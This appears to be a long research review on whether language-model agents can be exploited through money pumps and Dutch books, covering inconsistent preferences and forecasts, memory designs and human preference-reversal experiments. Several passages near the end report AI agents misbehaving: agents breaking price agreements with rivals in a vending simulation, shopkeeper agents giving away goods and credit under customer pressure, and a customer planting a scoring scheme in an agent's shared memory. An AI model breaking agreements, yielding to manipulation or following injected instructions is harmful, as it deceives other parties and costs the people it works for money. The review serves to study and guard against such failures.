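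Some of the cycles came from the order of the options. The researchers assigned the two positions at random, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect choose at random and show cycles in about a quarter of the sets. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened slightly, to −0.60. For the work tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

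They argue that a model with cycles is incoherent whether position bias or something else causes them. The cause matters to a dealer, because he may be able to choose the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two equally attractive work tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. A dealer who wrote the whole request could list his own camera first every time and get such a model to trade in either direction. He would have much less to gain with GPT-5.4, which in the question-answering test would pick the second of two equally attractive options about 59 percent of the time. Models that reasoned before answering generally had smaller position biases.

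*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models compare long answers to the same question and counted the sets of three answers in which a model's verdicts formed a cycle. The rate was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude sets in which the same answer won the first two comparisons, since no cycle is then possible, so they would be lower as shares of all sets. Judging someone else's writing is also quite different from deciding what to buy.

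The moral choices collected by Wasson and colleagues contain a higher rate of cycles. Llama 4 was the only model whose averaged answers did not form a consistent ranking. In its answers, 11 of the 35 possible sets of three moral principles formed a cycle, while random choices would produce about nine.

The 90 percent version of the fixed-ranking test is more useful for judging how safe a model would be, because a model that passed it would leave a patient dealer few mistakes to exploit. Answers to only 8 of the 60 question sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's usual answers fitted a single ranking in nine of its 12 sets, but it never followed that ranking consistently enough to pass. The same models might do better if they could reason before answering.

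*Sparks of Rationality* supports that expectation, since the models it tested followed the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, more closely when they reasoned first. Its transitivity test allowed "indifferent" as an answer. One set of three options was telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent, which also leads to a death. Each prompt printed in the paper contains a single pair and no earlier answers, which suggests separate contexts, although the paper does not say so. The models always gave their highest-scoring answer, so any cycles did not come from random sampling. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often failed basic requirements and were unsuitable for economic settings.

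Reasoning does not remove every inconsistency. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning both on and off, again with forced choices. Andrews sums up the result as "substantial residual incoherence". The choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* may have been more orderly because a model can compare the returns and risks of investments numerically, which makes investments easier to rank than moral violations.

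A model could also be consistent within each conversation and still lose money across several, if something in the text changes its attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to imagine that it was afraid or angry. When "afraid", it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount. When "angry", it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less. A dealer who could control the imagined emotion might buy a gamble worth $105 on average from the "afraid" agent for $100 and sell it to the "angry" one for $110. In practice the developer writes the instructions and the dealer writes only the offer, so the dealer would have to produce both effects through the wording of the offer.

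## Experiments on probabilities asked for separately

Probabilities are easier to test in separate conversations than preferences. A researcher who asks about preferences between cameras has to find a cycle before exploiting it, whereas the laws of probability already determine which answers to related forecasting questions are consistent with each other. In addition, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains pays the same amount regardless of what its owner bought earlier. A researcher can therefore collect a model's probabilities one at a time and calculate which bets would guarantee a profit at those odds.

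### One question per session

Andrews and Sarkar asked models to forecast stock returns. Each request listed a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked for the probability that the next day's scaled return, z, would fall in a given range. Four ranges covered every possibility: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Combining them gives 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "z is between −1 and 1". The model gave its answer to four decimal places. In the basic version, the request did not name the company.

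Each of the 14 questions was asked in its own session. The sample covered two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. Fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave 365,100 answers in total.

All but 19,600 of those answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed experiments partly because it seemed unusually consistent in early trials. OpenAI had also released it before the sample dates, so the model could not have learned the actual returns in training. The results below on wording, repetition and grouping all come from this model.

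### The arbitrage profit

The test treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. It then finds the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

- pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and so the price of a ticket on it.
- bᵢ is the number of tickets on event i that the bettor buys from the model. A negative number means that the bettor sells tickets to the model.
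- j stands for a possible outcome, which here is one of the four basic ranges.
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens under outcome j, and 0 if it does not.

The sum is the bettor's total gain under one outcome. The minimum picks the outcome that is worst for the bettor, and the maximum picks the bets that do best in that worst case. The limit on the total number of tickets keeps the profit finite.

In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges for a total of 26.11 cents and sells a third of a ticket on the full range for 27.22 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the smaller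 ranges and pays out a third of a dollar on the full range. Otherwise no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents either way, an arbitrage profit of about 0.011.

This figure also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. Raising both parts and lowering the whole by 1.1 percentage points each would remove the conflict, and any other fix would have to change at least one answer by at least that much. For comparison, the prices in Goldstein's casino example would give an arbitrage profit of about 0.13.

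### How much the answers conflict

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per $1 ticket. The bettor could guarantee at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least a cent on 6. Rounding to four decimal places could account for no more than 0.005 cents.

Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199. Making its 14 answers consistent would typically mean changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

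The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and lower is better. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But consistent forecasts can still be bad. Someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow, for example, is perfectly consistent.

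Questions about two stocks at once produced more conflicts. Andrews and Sarkar asked the 14 questions about each stock, then added 16 about combinations, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. The added questions raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the average profit for single stocks in the basic test.

Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, so part of this increase could come from the number of questions. Andrews and Sarkar checked this by comparing sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both stocks. In the linked sets, the four combined questions covered every case of a single event. For example, they asked for the probability that stock A falls sharply while stock B lands in each of the four ranges, so the four answers should add up to the probability that A falls sharply. In the other sets, each combined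 question belonged to a different event, so no such sum applied. The arbitrage profit was about 0.001 higher in the linked sets. In a similar comparison with one stock over two days, the difference was about 0.002.

### Remarks that should not matter

In another experiment, each request included one of seven short notes from the person asking. Most of the notes made the answers less consistent, some by a factor of about ten. Inconsistency rose most with the notes from a user who was "feeling really optimistic" about the stock and from one who knew little about forecasting but whose gut feeling was about 70 percent. Even a mention of that morning's coffee, or of a phone battery at 70 percent, had a statistically significant effect.

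A number in the note could cause conflicts by pulling every answer towards it. Suppose a model would normally give 50 percent to an event happening and 50 percent to it not happening, but the note moves both answers to 55. The answers then add up to 110 percent, and a bettor can make a guaranteed 5 cents per ticket. A forecaster could reasonably treat a user's optimism as weak evidence about a stock, but it should then raise some probabilities and lower others to match.

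Showing the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more consistent, but telling it to start from those frequencies made them much less consistent. Naming the company reduced consistency slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it more. Developers therefore can't assume that giving an agent more useful information will make it harder to exploit.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* found conflicts in forecasts of political and economic events too. It asked three models related questions in separate chats, and for almost every combination of model and probability rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60 percent chance that Russia would control at least 70 percent of Donbas by a certain date, and an 80 percent chance that it would control at least 75 percent. A bettor could buy a ticket paying $1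 on the first outcome for 60 cents and sell one on the second for 80 cents. They would keep 20 cents whatever happened, and win another $1 if Russia's share was at least 70 percent but below 75 percent.

These yes-or-no results show how common conflicts are, but not how costly they are. Some of the paired questions also differ slightly in meaning, since a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down". The stock-return questions avoid this problem because their ranges are exact.

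### Asking the same question again

Random sampling is not the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's conflicts. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question five times at a temperature of 1, it gave the same answer all five times for 95 percent of the questions. Averaging the five answers before checking them reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly.

Stable answers are also convenient for a bettor, who can find the model's prices in advance and expect to get the same ones later.

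Other models vary more. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven newer models by asking for a probability directly and then, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a news source is careful, and a 90 percent chance that the source's report is true if it is careful and 40 percent if it isn't. When asked directly how likely the report is to be true, the model should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75 percent.

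Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average gaps between the direct and calculated answers. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would probably shrink them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted in all three wordings, and averaging would not remove those.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. A bettor would find little to exploit in such models on short problems like these.

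### Asking several questions at once

Andrews and Sarkar also varied how many of the 14 questions they put in each request. They report the direction and significance of the effects as follows.

| Questions in one request | Arbitrage profit compared with separate requests |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement | Lower |
| Two loosely related events | Higher |
| All 14 events | Almost zero, about what rounding alone would produce |

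A model that reads all 14 questions together can choose probabilities for the four basic ranges and add them up to get the other ten. A model that reads only an event and its complement can make those two answers add up to 100 percent, but they may still conflict with its answers for the other six pairs.

The loosely related pairs were mostly ranges that partly overlapped, such as "between −1 and 1" and "above 0". Neither answer determines the other, so the model has no simple sum to check, and the extra question may distract it as an irrelevant remark does. The higher profit for these pairs shows that adding forecasting questions to the context does not always help. GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent when the questions were closely connected logically.

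Grouping questions resembles giving the model memory, because both put related questions in its context. But grouped questions arrive together, before the model has answered any of them, so it can still consider the last question when it estimates the first probability.

An agent with memory has to answer the first question before it knows what will come next. Suppose it has already sold tickets on the two parts from the earlier example, at 40.00 and 38.33 cents. When someone asks about the whole, it must answer 78.33 percent to stay consistent, even if it would now prefer 81.67. It can revise its earlier estimates, but not the prices of tickets it has already sold. *From Prompts to Posteriors* kept earlier answers in the conversation, which made conflicts much rarer, but that is a different test from asking all the questions at once.

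Grouping also depends on someone supplying the related questions. A bettor who profits from the conflicts has no reason to do so.

### Checks and repairs for real forecasts

Logical consistency is easy to check for stock-return ranges but harder for most forecasting questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had a language model write logically related ones. They put each question to the forecaster separately and applied ten checks. One check compared a claim with its negation, another compared two wordings of the same claim, and others covered combined or conditional claims.

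Their measure is also a guaranteed profit, but against a trader whose prices move as the bettor buys and sells. If the model gives probability x to a claim and y to its negation, the profit is

−2 ln( √(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y) ).

The measure Paleka and colleagues used gives about 0.010 for answers of 50 and 60 percent, the level at which they counted a failure, and about 0.057 for answers of 89 and 1 percent. The formula Andrews and Sarkar used gives 0.05 in both cases, because both sums miss 100 percent by 10 points. Paleka and colleagues give more weight to errors near 0 or 100 percent, which makes sense because a change from 1 to 11 percent is much larger in relative terms than one from 50 to 60.

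OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check 58 percent of the time on the questions from prediction markets. Newer models have since replaced o1-mini, so the methods are now more useful than the failure rates.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair forecasts automatically. For each question, their program wrote a related one, got the model's forecasts for both, and replaced them with consistent ones. This made forecasts more consistent on the checks that the program used, but it did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the forecasts' accuracy.

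Repairing each conversation separately can also leave the conversations in conflict with each other. Suppose a model gives 50, 60 and 70 percent to three wordings of the same question. In one conversation, a program compares the first wording with the second and returns about 55 percent. In another, someone asks the second wording, and the program compares it with the third and returns about 65 percent.

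Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the model's reasoning as well as its probabilities. They generated a group of related questions for each original question and had a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer each one independently. They trained a second, smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revise the probabilities.

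| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in conflicts among events that should add up to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Adjustment of the numbers to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |

Averaging helped this forecaster much more than it helped GPT-OSS-120B, so chance variation probably matters more here. When Yuan and colleagues left out the reasoning, their own method's improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent.

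The method gives a forecaster some of the benefits of grouping without requiring the user to supply the related questions. But Yuan and colleagues measured consistency within each generated group. Two users who ask about an event and its complement in separate conversations would get answers based on different groups, and those answers might still conflict.

### Training against a betting adversary

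Training could make a model's answers agree across conversations without giving it memory, because every conversation uses the same weights. Dragonevskiy proposed this in September 2026. The method, described earlier, penalises a model by the profit a bettor could make from its answers. During training, the bettor compares answers to separate prompts, including prompts that state the same claim in different formats or languages.

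The penalty does not work well alone. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, which combined it with ordinary training on facts, two of the four runs produced models that were consistent but had largely stopped distinguishing true claims from false ones. A model can avoid the penalty by assigning every claim a probability of 50 percent, or by being confidently and consistently wrong. Andrews, who also proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty, warns that consistency has to complement other goals.

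Dragonevskiy then added a term that penalised inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth was known. With both terms, eight of ten runs met the stability standard he had set beforehand. A further experiment separated the effects of the two terms.

| Training | Claim and its negation | Same claim in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 28 cents | 12 cents |
| Facts and accuracy term | 12 cents | 14 cents |
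| Facts, accuracy term and betting penalty | 0.15 cents | 4 cents |

The middle column gives the median sure profit per dollar staked, and the last column gives the mean. The accuracy term accounted for part of the improvement on negation, but only the betting penalty reduced conflicts between formats. Those conflicts matter most for a model with many users, because they will phrase the same question in different ways.

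In these experiments the program already knew which questions were related and could calculate the best bets exactly. In another experiment, a small neural network had to find good bets itself. It divided its money among four sets of bets that might guarantee a profit and four decoys that never could, without being told which were which. The share it put on the genuine sets rose from about half to 75 percent. Ordinary text would require a bettor that can learn to spot useful comparisons, because nobody labels the related questions. So far the method has worked on questions built from templates, with models of up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which are small by current standards.

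Chandak and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), with more mixed results. Their 8-billion-parameter model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15 percent overall but rose by 46 percent on the negation check, making one of the simplest Dutch books more profitable.

### From stated odds to accepted bets

The profits in these experiments are hypothetical, since nobody placed a bet and the models never chose to trade. Andrews and Sarkar say that the forecasts are "not tradable" and that their profit figures measure incoherence, not financial returns.

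The calculation assumes that a model would both buy and sell at its stated probability. A real trading agent could protect itself by charging a margin. If it bought tickets for 1.2 cents less than its stated probability and sold them for 1.2 cents more, the bettor in the three-ticket example would lose money. A margin as large as the arbitrage profit prevents every Dutch book on the questions tested. On an average stock-day, that margin would be about a fifth of a cent for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, and few people would trade at a 20-cent margin.

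Some evidence suggests that models act on the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about patients who might have kidney disease, players in a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for probabilities in several forms and for decisions, including whether to take bets with stated payoffs. In the most capable models, the probabilities predicted the decisions well. Weaker models were less predictable and more often gave inconsistent answers, such as putting an event at 60 percent but turning down a bet on it at 2 to 1.

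*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested whether stated probabilities contain all the information that models use in medical decisions. The probabilities often left some of it out, although only a little for the strongest models.

A Dutch book requires more precision than either study tested. A model may be much more willing to bet on an event it considers 80 percent likely than on one it considers 40 percent likely, yet still refuse to pay exactly 40 cents for a ticket on the less likely event. In the three-ticket example, the bettor's profit comes from a 3.34-cent gap, and refusing any one of the three trades would turn the sure gain into a gamble.

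## What changes when the agent is given memory

A developer can add some of the missing history to each new context. How much this protects the agent depends on what the software stores, whose trades it covers and how the agent uses the text. The table compares five amounts of memory at the third camera offer, when the agent has camera C and $98 and the dealer offers camera B in exchange for C and $1. The trade record and past conversations in the table cover only the current customer, because the software files them under that customer's account.

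| Memory in the context | What the agent can detect | Pumps that still work | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Which camera the dealer wants and which he offers | All of them | Trust the dealer about what it owns |
| Holdings only | That it has C and $98 | The three-trade pump, up to any spending limit | Compare its money with the limit |
| Trades with this customer | That it once had B and $100 | The same trades under several names | Look for B in the list and compare the money then and now |
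| Full conversations with this customer | The same, plus the offers it refused and the reasons it gave | The same trades under several names | Find the relevant lines in a long text |
| Trades with all customers | A loop that runs through several customers | Trades missing from the record, and goods that return under a new description | Connect trades with different people and recognise the same camera |

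Unlike the agent in the earlier examples, which always had information about its holdings, an agent with no memory at all cannot determine whether it has $98 left or nothing. Stating the holdings solves that problem but does not stop the pump. Adding a limit to the instructions, such as no more trades once the money falls to $95, would cap the collector's loss at $5, but it would also stop the agent from buying a camera the collector really wanted.

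With a list of past trades, the agent can refuse to complete a loop. A dealer can get around this by opening several accounts. He makes the first two trades from one account. He then switches to a second account, whose file is empty, sells B back to the agent, and gives it A for B again. He would offer C next, but the second file now shows that the agent had C earlier with more money, so he needs a third account. He earns at most $2 per account, so he would need 15 accounts to take $30. If accounts are free, having to open more of them is only an inconvenience.

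Storing full conversations also gives the agent a record of the offers it refused. An agent that cannot compare two options needs this record to follow Thornley's rule of never choosing something worse than an option it turned down. Storing full conversations doesn't stop a dealer who uses several accounts, because each account still has its own history.

A record shared across customers closes that gap, but it also brings one customer's business into another's conversation. The dealer might still fit a new strap to camera B and offer it as camera D. The agent then has to decide whether the strap makes it a different camera, which it can't determine from a record of trades.

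### Money pumps run on people

People remember their earlier trades without being given a record. Some people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Economists have run money pumps on people who showed these preference reversals to find out whether losing money would stop the reversals.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published one such experiment in 1985, and Braga (2003) describes its design in *Preference Reversal*. Subjects chose between the gambles in each of six pairs and priced all 12 gambles. In one group, whenever a subject had chosen one gamble in a pair but priced the other higher, the experimenter then ran one round of trades for real money. A subject who chose gamble P but priced P at $3 and D at $5 had to buy D for $5, swap it for P and sell P back for $3, losing $2. The other group did the same tasks without the pump. Both groups then repeated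 the procedure once. The experimenter did not announce the pump, but told subjects to expect any transaction that fitted their decisions.

| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the group that lost money and by about a ninth in the other group. Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone has exploited them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the group that lost money started with more reversals and ended with nearly the same number as the other group. Its price gaps, which are the amounts a subject loses, also shrank by 46 percent, compared with 29 percent in the other group. After one round of losses, these subjects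 still reversed more than one pair in four.

Chu and Chu (1990) got a much larger effect by pumping people immediately and repeatedly. They showed 83 subjects one pair of gambles at a time and asked for a preference and two "fair" prices. If the answers conflicted, the subject went through a round of losing trades and then answered again about the same pair. This repeated until the answers no longer conflicted, and then the next pair appeared.

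On the first pair, 29 subjects reversed and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. According to Braga's figures, 16 subjects reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third. By the third pair, 40 subjects had been through the pump at least once, and only one of them reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had never lost money to it. Those who had lost money had already shown they were prone to reversals, so the difference is good evidence that they learned from their losses.

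It is less clear what the subjects learned. Chu and Chu never let anyone play the gambles, and Braga points out that this made the subjects' preferences between them irrelevant. A subject could avoid every loss by naming any two prices in the right order. Neither experiment let people turn down a trade that followed from their own answers. Both tested whether people would change their answers, whereas an agent with a trade record can keep its preferences and decline the last trade.

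The lesson seems to carry over to new tasks. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review two later studies. In 2003, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people who had been through a pump also became more consistent about hypothetical gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mostly by lowering their price for the riskier gamble. Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that explaining money pumps with made-up examples also worked, without any real losses. A developer could try this with a language model by adding a one-paragraph explanation to the instructions included in every new conversation.

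Ordinary trading experience may not be enough to end preference reversals. When Loomes and colleagues had people trade gambles in repeated markets without a pump, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not decay. Cox and Grether had found in 1996 that reversals did decay in sealed-bid auctions for real money. People who chose the safer gamble priced the riskier one higher in 75 percent of cases in the first round of bids, but in only 28 percent in the fifth. Loomes and colleagues suspect that such declines come partly from people moving their bids towards earlier market prices, which lowers the price of the riskier gamble most.

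Some of the reversals may also have been mistakes. *Preference Reversals*, a later reanalysis by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, finds that when payments reward truthful answers, stable preferences plus random error explain people's choices and prices as well as any model could. If so, a pump may have made subjects more careful without changing what they wanted.

### Agents that keep their own notes

The closest comparisons between one conversation and several test language models' forecasts rather than paid trades. Those forecasts conflicted much less often when the model could see its earlier answers or was asked all the related questions together. Long business simulations instead test whether an agent uses its own records over months of trading.

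*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. In most experiments, the agent could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although a typical run used about 25 million. To make up for this, it could write to a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a database it could search by meaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task once. In its best run it kept track of stock and average daily sales, and noticed that weekends were busier. But it also wrote a long summary on its scratchpad every day and never retrieved any of them. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may have helped it reason, but without retrieving them, the agent could not have used them to recognise a camera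 it had sold 40 days earlier.

Forgetting did not explain most of the collapses. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's context filled up and when its business failed. In its shortest run of about 18 simulated days, Sonnet assumed an order had arrived when it had not, failed to restock the machine and decided the business was finished. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

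Those models are long out of date, and the tests have become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. In a competitive version in 2026, three models ran rival machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) counts 11 agreements that Claude Opus 5 broke. A rival that kept to the agreed price would have lost sales, but this is not a money pump, because the rival would not have paid to get back something it used to own.

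### Cycles, poor bargains and repeated concessions

A record of past trades can reveal a money pump, but it may not help the agent avoid a poor bargain, which loses money in a single trade. To avoid one, the agent needs to know what the goods cost or would sell for elsewhere, and its own history may contain neither.

Language models running real shops have lost money mostly through bad deals, and they have often repeated the same ones. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The agent announced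 a plan to end the discount codes, then brought them back within days.

A note reading "no more discount codes" might have helped here if the agent had read and followed it. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial challenges in the project, but it also suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. An agent with that tendency may have a record of yesterday's discount and treat it as a reason to give another.

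Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The shopkeeper now had software for tracking customers and orders, and its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. The developers also told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting, and Anthropic lists such procedures among the most effective changes. The business largely stopped having unprofitable weeks. The models, tools and instructions all changed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the customer records.

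Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to control the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these lost the shop the entire payment. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

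Combining discounts with refunds could create a true money pump. Suppose a customer buys a $20 item for $15 with a discount code, then returns it for a refund of the full $20. The shop has its item back but has lost $5, and the customer can start again. A record of the price paid would stop this. Anthropic describes no such case. Employees did try to buy gold bars below market value, which they could have resold elsewhere for a profit at the shop's expense.

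The nearest thing to a cycle is in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in company offices. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for 1,000 of these, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. He ended up with $49,000 of credit without spending any money, and he could in principle have done it again. But the first step was already a terrible deal for the agent, and forgetting probably doesn't explain what happened, because it all happened so quickly.

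Reminders worked better than history in some of these cases. Andon Labs reports that telling an agent to consider profit and whether its plans were feasible could counteract the steady requests for favours. In one sale, everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

### How memory can fail or do harm

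Stored history can fail to protect the agent in several ways. The software may shorten it to a summary such as "the collector traded for a lighter camera in March", which leaves out the fee and the camera that the agent gave up. The agent then could not tell from the summary that an offer would complete a loop. The agent may also fail to look things up. Andon Labs found that agents gave customers false information when the correct facts no longer fitted in the context, or when the agents forgot to check with a tool. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) warns that false entries in stored records can also mislead trading agents.

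When an agent's memory is shared across customers, one customer can influence how it treats all the others. A customer at one of the Andon Labs machines asked the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent also did this with other customers, and seemed to prioritize raising the scores over making a profit. It sold $50 credits for $1 under this scheme.

An early answer can also become an anchor for later ones. Loomes and colleagues describe people adjusting their bids towards earlier market prices, even when those prices carry no information about what the goods are worth to them. A trade record could affect an agent similarly. If the record lists two swaps at $1 each, the agent may treat $1 as the normal fee and accept a third swap more readily than it would without the record.

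The best evidence that a longer history can make agents behave worse comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*. They had copies of the same model play one of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. In each game, a player gains in the short run by acting selfishly, but the players do better overall if they cooperate. The agents knew another round was very likely and were told to maximise their long-run rewards. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds an agent could read, from none to 80, and ran every combination three times.

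Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 pairings of seven models with four games, in some cases by a very large amount. In the other 10, the agents cooperated at least 95 percent of the time regardless of history length.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 past rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 past rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
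| Llama 4 Scout, Public Goods Game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Trust Game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Gemma's total reward in the Trust Game fell by about 40 percent, so cooperating less did not protect the agents. Having no history was usually bad too, because agents that could not see the previous round tended to act selfishly from the start. In the pairings where memory did harm, cooperation generally peaked when agents could see five or fewer past rounds.

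The content of the history reduced cooperation more than its length did. When Liu and colleagues kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real history with an invented one in which everybody cooperated, much of the cooperation returned. They think one selfish move leads to retaliation, which stays in the visible history for many rounds and makes further retaliation more likely. Outcomes also varied more between runs of the same game when the visible history was long, which fits the idea that early accidents have lasting effects. Turning off written reasoning often reduced the decline in cooperation.

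They also trained one of the affected models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the Public Goods Game. After this training, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, including in three games it had not been trained on. Nearly all of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate and not only to think ahead.

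All seven models are open and well behind the best current ones, so the figures may not apply to today's leading agents. The games also differ from the camera pump, in which accepting the dealer's offers is the mistake. An agent that grew more suspicious as its record got longer might well refuse to buy back camera B. It might also refuse a good offer from an honest dealer, and experimenters who counted only completed cycles would score this as an improvement.

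### Consistent preferences or a refusal to close the loop

Sarah Lichtenstein's interview with a student after one of her experiments shows that someone can understand a money pump and still keep the preferences behind it. In the transcript, published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, bet A offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise loses 150. Bet B offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise loses 100. Each is worth about 385 points on average. The student had chosen B all three times, but he most recently priced A at 550 points and B at 400.

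In an imaginary trade, Lichtenstein sold a man bet A for 550 points, swapped it for bet B and bought B back for 401. The man noticed at once that he had lost 149 points, and agreed that his answers were inconsistent. He said he might change something if he had more time to think, but that lowering his price for A to 399 "wouldn't be right" and that he would still be happier playing B. He could have refused a second round without changing any of his three answers.

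Loomes and colleagues argue that obvious money pumps are found in everyday life mainly in confidence tricks. They suspect that people usually avoid being pumped less because their preferences are consistent than because they have simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. An agent with a record of its trades and a rule against completing a loop of trades has the same kind of protection.

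Removing the record would not separate the two possibilities, because a model whose weights have not changed will go back to its old choices in either case. A better experiment keeps a record in the context and varies its contents. In one condition, the record shows two swaps that make the next offer complete a loop. In the other, it shows two $1 purchases of lenses, so the same offer does not complete a loop. A simple program could make these earlier trades for the collector so that the records are true. Each of the three swaps in the cycle (A for B, C for A and B for C, with a $1 fee) should serve as the next offer in both conditions.

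One more offer tests whether the agent has become suspicious of trades in general. The record shows that the agent once had B and $100, and it now has C and $98. The dealer offers B and $5 for C. Accepting would leave the agent with B and $103, so a rule against losing money in a loop gives it no reason to refuse.

| Agent | Swaps accepted when each would close a loop | Swaps accepted with the lens record | Offer of B and $5 for C |
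|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences, ignores the record | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Accepts |
| Cyclic preferences, refuses to close loops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Accepts |
| Fixed ranking A, B, C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Accepts |
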